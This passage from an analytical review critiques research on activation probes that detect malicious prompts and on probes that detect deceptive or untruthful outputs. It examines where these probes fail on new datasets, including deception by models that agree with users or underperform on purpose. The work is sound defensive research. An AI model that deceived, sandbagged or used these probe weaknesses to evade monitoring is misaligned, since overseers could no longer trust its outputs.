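The mean of the 17 accuracies is 80.6% and their standard deviation is 16.4 points. Chance would contribute at most about 2.5 points, even for the smallest dataset, so nearly all of the spread comes from differences between datasets. A 95% prediction interval for the accuracy on another dataset would start at about 45%. Fomin's 95% interval for the AUC, 0.911 to 0.915, omits the variation between datasets because it treats every prompt as independent.

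A dataset that is easy for one probe can be hard for another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the malicious prompts in InjecAgent, but the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

Some datasets are hard even when training includes data from them. Accuracy on Deepset's official test split was 80.2%, barely above the 77.7% with Deepset held out. On Jayavibhav, accuracy was 94.5% on the test split and 69.1% with the dataset held out, so most of the held-out errors there come from the dataset being new. The comparison is rough, since the two scores use different prompts and Deepset's test split has only 116 of them.

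### Datasets with a single class

Accuracy depends only on missed attacks when every prompt in a dataset is malicious, and only on false alarms when every prompt is benign. The Llama probe averaged 73% on the malicious datasets and 94% on the benign ones, so the standard deviation of 16.4 points reflects both differences between datasets and differences between the two kinds of error.

Lowering the threshold would raise accuracy on malicious prompts and reduce it on benign ones. Fomin measured accuracy with the threshold fixed at 0.5, although the best value for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from a misplaced threshold, not from poor ranking of the prompts.

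AUC doesn't require a threshold but is undefined within the 11 single-class datasets, so Fomin pooled the predictions from all 17 probes. As with the Parkinson's voice data, scores from different models may be on different scales. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles*, a study of eye-movement classifiers, Mozaffari and Nadi (2026) warn that such differences can bias a pooled AUC, usually downward when the signal is weak. AUC compares the scores of malicious and benign prompts in pairs. In Fomin's benchmark, 98% of these pairs contain prompts from different datasets, which are scored by two different probes in the held-out test. The five probes from the random split are much more alike, because each trained on a random four fifths of the same data. Pooling may therefore lower the held-out AUC more than the random-split AUC and exaggerate the gap.

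A small neural network had nearly the same average held-out accuracy as the linear probe (79.7% against 80.6%) but a lower pooled AUC (0.841 against 0.912). The AUC may be lower simply because the network's scores were less comparable from one fold to the next.

The mix of classes in training causes a second bias. The training data are 41% malicious when Mosscap is held out and 52% when Dolly is, so each holdout lowers the training share of the class being tested. Austin and colleagues showed that such a shift usually lowers a pooled AUC. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of the effect.

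The mixed datasets avoid both problems if the developer scores each one separately. For five of them, Fomin reports an average gap of 12.5 points, so the gap does not depend on single-class test sets. Fomin left out BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, and says that including it would raise the average to 41.1 points. That figure can't describe the Llama probe in the table, because the probe's 63.1% accuracy on BIPIA means its gap there is at most 37 points, which could raise the average to only about 21. The 12.5 may also come from a different set-up, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large the gap is.

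### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin next trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time when given the raw activations and 96.6% when given the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that converts the 4,096 activations into 131,072 numbers, called features, of which only about 47 are nonzero at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

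Fomin compares the classifier's 96.6% accuracy with a chance level of 5.6%, or one in 18. Always guessing BIPIA would score 14%, and a rule based only on whether the prompt was malicious could reach 23%. The classifier scores far above both, so the activations encode which dataset a prompt came from, whether or not the detector uses that information.

To find out which features the detector's weights owe to particular datasets, Fomin retrained a probe on the autoencoder features with each dataset left out. If w_j is the weight of feature j in the full probe and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i, the coefficient retention is

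r_j = min_i (w_j^(−i) / w_j).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. When datasets are left out one at a time, the weight stays between 1.8 and 2.1 for most of them but drops to 0.3 without Mosscap. The feature's retention for Mosscap is then 0.3/2.0 = 0.15. A negative retention means that the weight changed sign.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 met this definition. The count depends on the cut-off, with 7 features below 0.3 and 28 below 0.7. Six of the 14 were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so a developer who only compared how often features were active would have missed them.

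Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. Six of the features depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the examples of one kind of attack, so a feature that correctly recognised that kind of attack would also lose its weight without Mosscap. A shortcut can also have high retention. If several malicious datasets share a format, a feature that responds to the format will keep its weight whichever of them Fomin removes.

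### Deleting features and removing directions

Deleting the 14 features barely changed the average held-out AUC over the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 0.028 on Deepset and fell by 0.024 on Jayavibhav. Fomin concludes that other features make up for the deleted ones, and does not claim that the 14 cause the gap.

The test could not answer that question because it measured only the held-out score. A feature that identifies Mosscap could raise the score under a random split, where Mosscap also appears in the training data, without affecting accuracy on Deepset. Deleting the features and repeating the random split would show how much they contribute to the 0.996. But a small change would not prove that the original probe did not use them, because a retrained probe can switch to redundant features, as Mozaffari and Nadi point out.

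Removing whole directions had a clearer effect. Fomin took the 16 directions that a dataset classifier used to separate the 17 datasets and removed them from the raw activations. Held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points on average, compared with 0.02 points for 16 random directions. The detector's own weights also overlapped with the dataset directions, which contained 9.2% of the weights' norm, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

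Fomin takes this as evidence that information about the dataset and information about malice partly overlap in the activations. They do overlap on this benchmark, but they would even if the language model represented them separately. Mosscap prompts are malicious and Dolly prompts are benign, so the directions that separate the two datasets must include some of the class direction. Calculating the dataset directions within each class would reduce this problem. The random directions also matched the dataset directions in number but not in how much variation they removed.

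Accuracy changed much more on some datasets than on average, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Both datasets contain only malicious prompts, so a general shift in the scores across the 0.5 threshold could produce either result. Without benign prompts in the same formats, accuracy can't show whether the detector became better at distinguishing malicious prompts from benign ones.

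### Seven attempted repairs

Fomin tried seven ways to improve accuracy on new datasets, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

| Repair | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Same, with the square root of the size | −0.5 |
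| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance the two classes | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Set 22 dataset-dependent features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these repairs raised average accuracy by even one point. The 8.4-point gap is in AUC, so the changes in accuracy can't be used to calculate what share of the gap a repair closed.

The class counts explain much of this. Reweighting changes how much each dataset counts, but it can't supply the missing benign Mosscap prompts or malicious Dolly prompts. The original probe already gave the classes equal weight, so balancing them again could correct little. Training against the second network and removing directions are both meant to erase information about which dataset a prompt came from, but in the single-class datasets that information also reveals the class. Zeroing features leaves thousands of others that may carry the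 same information.

Fomin did only a reasonable amount of tuning and found no settings for the second network that were both better and stable across random seeds. A more careful version might do better. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for Google's language model, reports that broad generalisation required both the right probe architecture and training on diverse data.

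### What is established and what is open

The study gives good evidence that a random split overstates how well these probes detect malicious prompts from a new dataset. The gap appears with four language models and in mixed datasets. Other researchers have found similar drops. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious inputs scored above 98% on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 points of accuracy on new data.

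Released detectors can also rank very differently from one benchmark to another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) ranked 15 of them on several benchmarks by how many attacks they caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree fully and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.01 between one pair of benchmarks and 0.28 between another. Rankings by false alarms carried over better, with a τ of 0.67. A developer who chose a detector by its detection score on one benchmark could easily end up with one that does poorly on another.

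Fomin's study doesn't establish what causes the gap. The probes may rely on formats, their training data may lack examples of some kinds of attack, or both. The pooled AUC may also add some error. Changing the suspected cue would help separate these explanations. Fomin could put benign requests after Mosscap's opening instruction and count how many the probe flags.

Results on public datasets also may not match performance on a company's own traffic, where malicious prompts are likely rarer and attackers can adapt to the detector. The Llama probe flagged 6.8% of benign prompts at a threshold of 0.5 and 3.7% at 0.9. Zenity Labs' post about the work, *Looking Inside*, describes this false positive rate as still quite high and recommends the probe only as one part of a larger system.

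### Truth probes on new kinds of lie

Probes for truthfulness can fail on new data even when a statement's dataset doesn't predict whether it is true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. They built datasets for five kinds of truth, such as empirical facts and facts within fiction. Four of these datasets have equal numbers of true and false statements, so predicting truth from the dataset alone would give an AUC of 0.5.

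Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, and probes for the five ordinary kinds of lie worked well on one another's data. But their AUC was only about 0.55 on two other kinds. In one, the language model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as the lie because it went against that instruction. A probe trained on this second kind had an AUC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds. Much of this reversal probably comes from the change in what counted as a lie.

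Their test is harsher than Fomin's in one respect, because they trained each probe on one dataset instead of 16. When they trained one probe on all the datasets, it did well on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one dataset fails to find it. But the combined probe was trained on other examples from every test dataset, so its score corresponds to Fomin's 0.996, not the 0.912. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may still evade a broadly trained probe. Training a probe on all but one kind of lie and then testing it on the one left out would check this directly.

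They could also account for almost all of the variation in how well probes transferred. For two probes with weights a and b, they calculated

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the weights. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the close fit is not surprising. If a probe trained on the new dataset is nearly perfect, another probe whose scores agree with it will also do well. A developer needs labels from the new dataset to train that comparison probe, so the measure explains a failure better than it predicts one.

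A repair has partly worked for deception probes. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on those two datasets reached 0.936 and 0.869, so the activations contained the information, but the original probe had learned a direction that did not generalize.

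Yoo and Skapars split the training activations into 100 principal components and asked a language model to judge, from example texts, which ones described a general contrast. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components scored 0.881 and 0.662. Measured against an upper limit set by components chosen with labels from the new data, the repair closed 78% of the first gap and 25% of the second. The evidence comes from one language model and one training dataset, but this method selects for general meaning, whereas several of Fomin's repairs tried to erase the dataset's identity.

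von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran the kind of test that Fomin's study lacks. They built three datasets in which a suspected cue pointed the wrong way, for example by making the true answer break a formatting instruction and the false one follow it. Each of eight existing probes failed at least one of the three tests. They also found that in their own data the opening instruction alone predicted whether an answer was true, so they made a second version in which true and false answers follow the same instruction. For malicious prompts, the equivalent would be to collect benign text in every format that the malicious datasets use.
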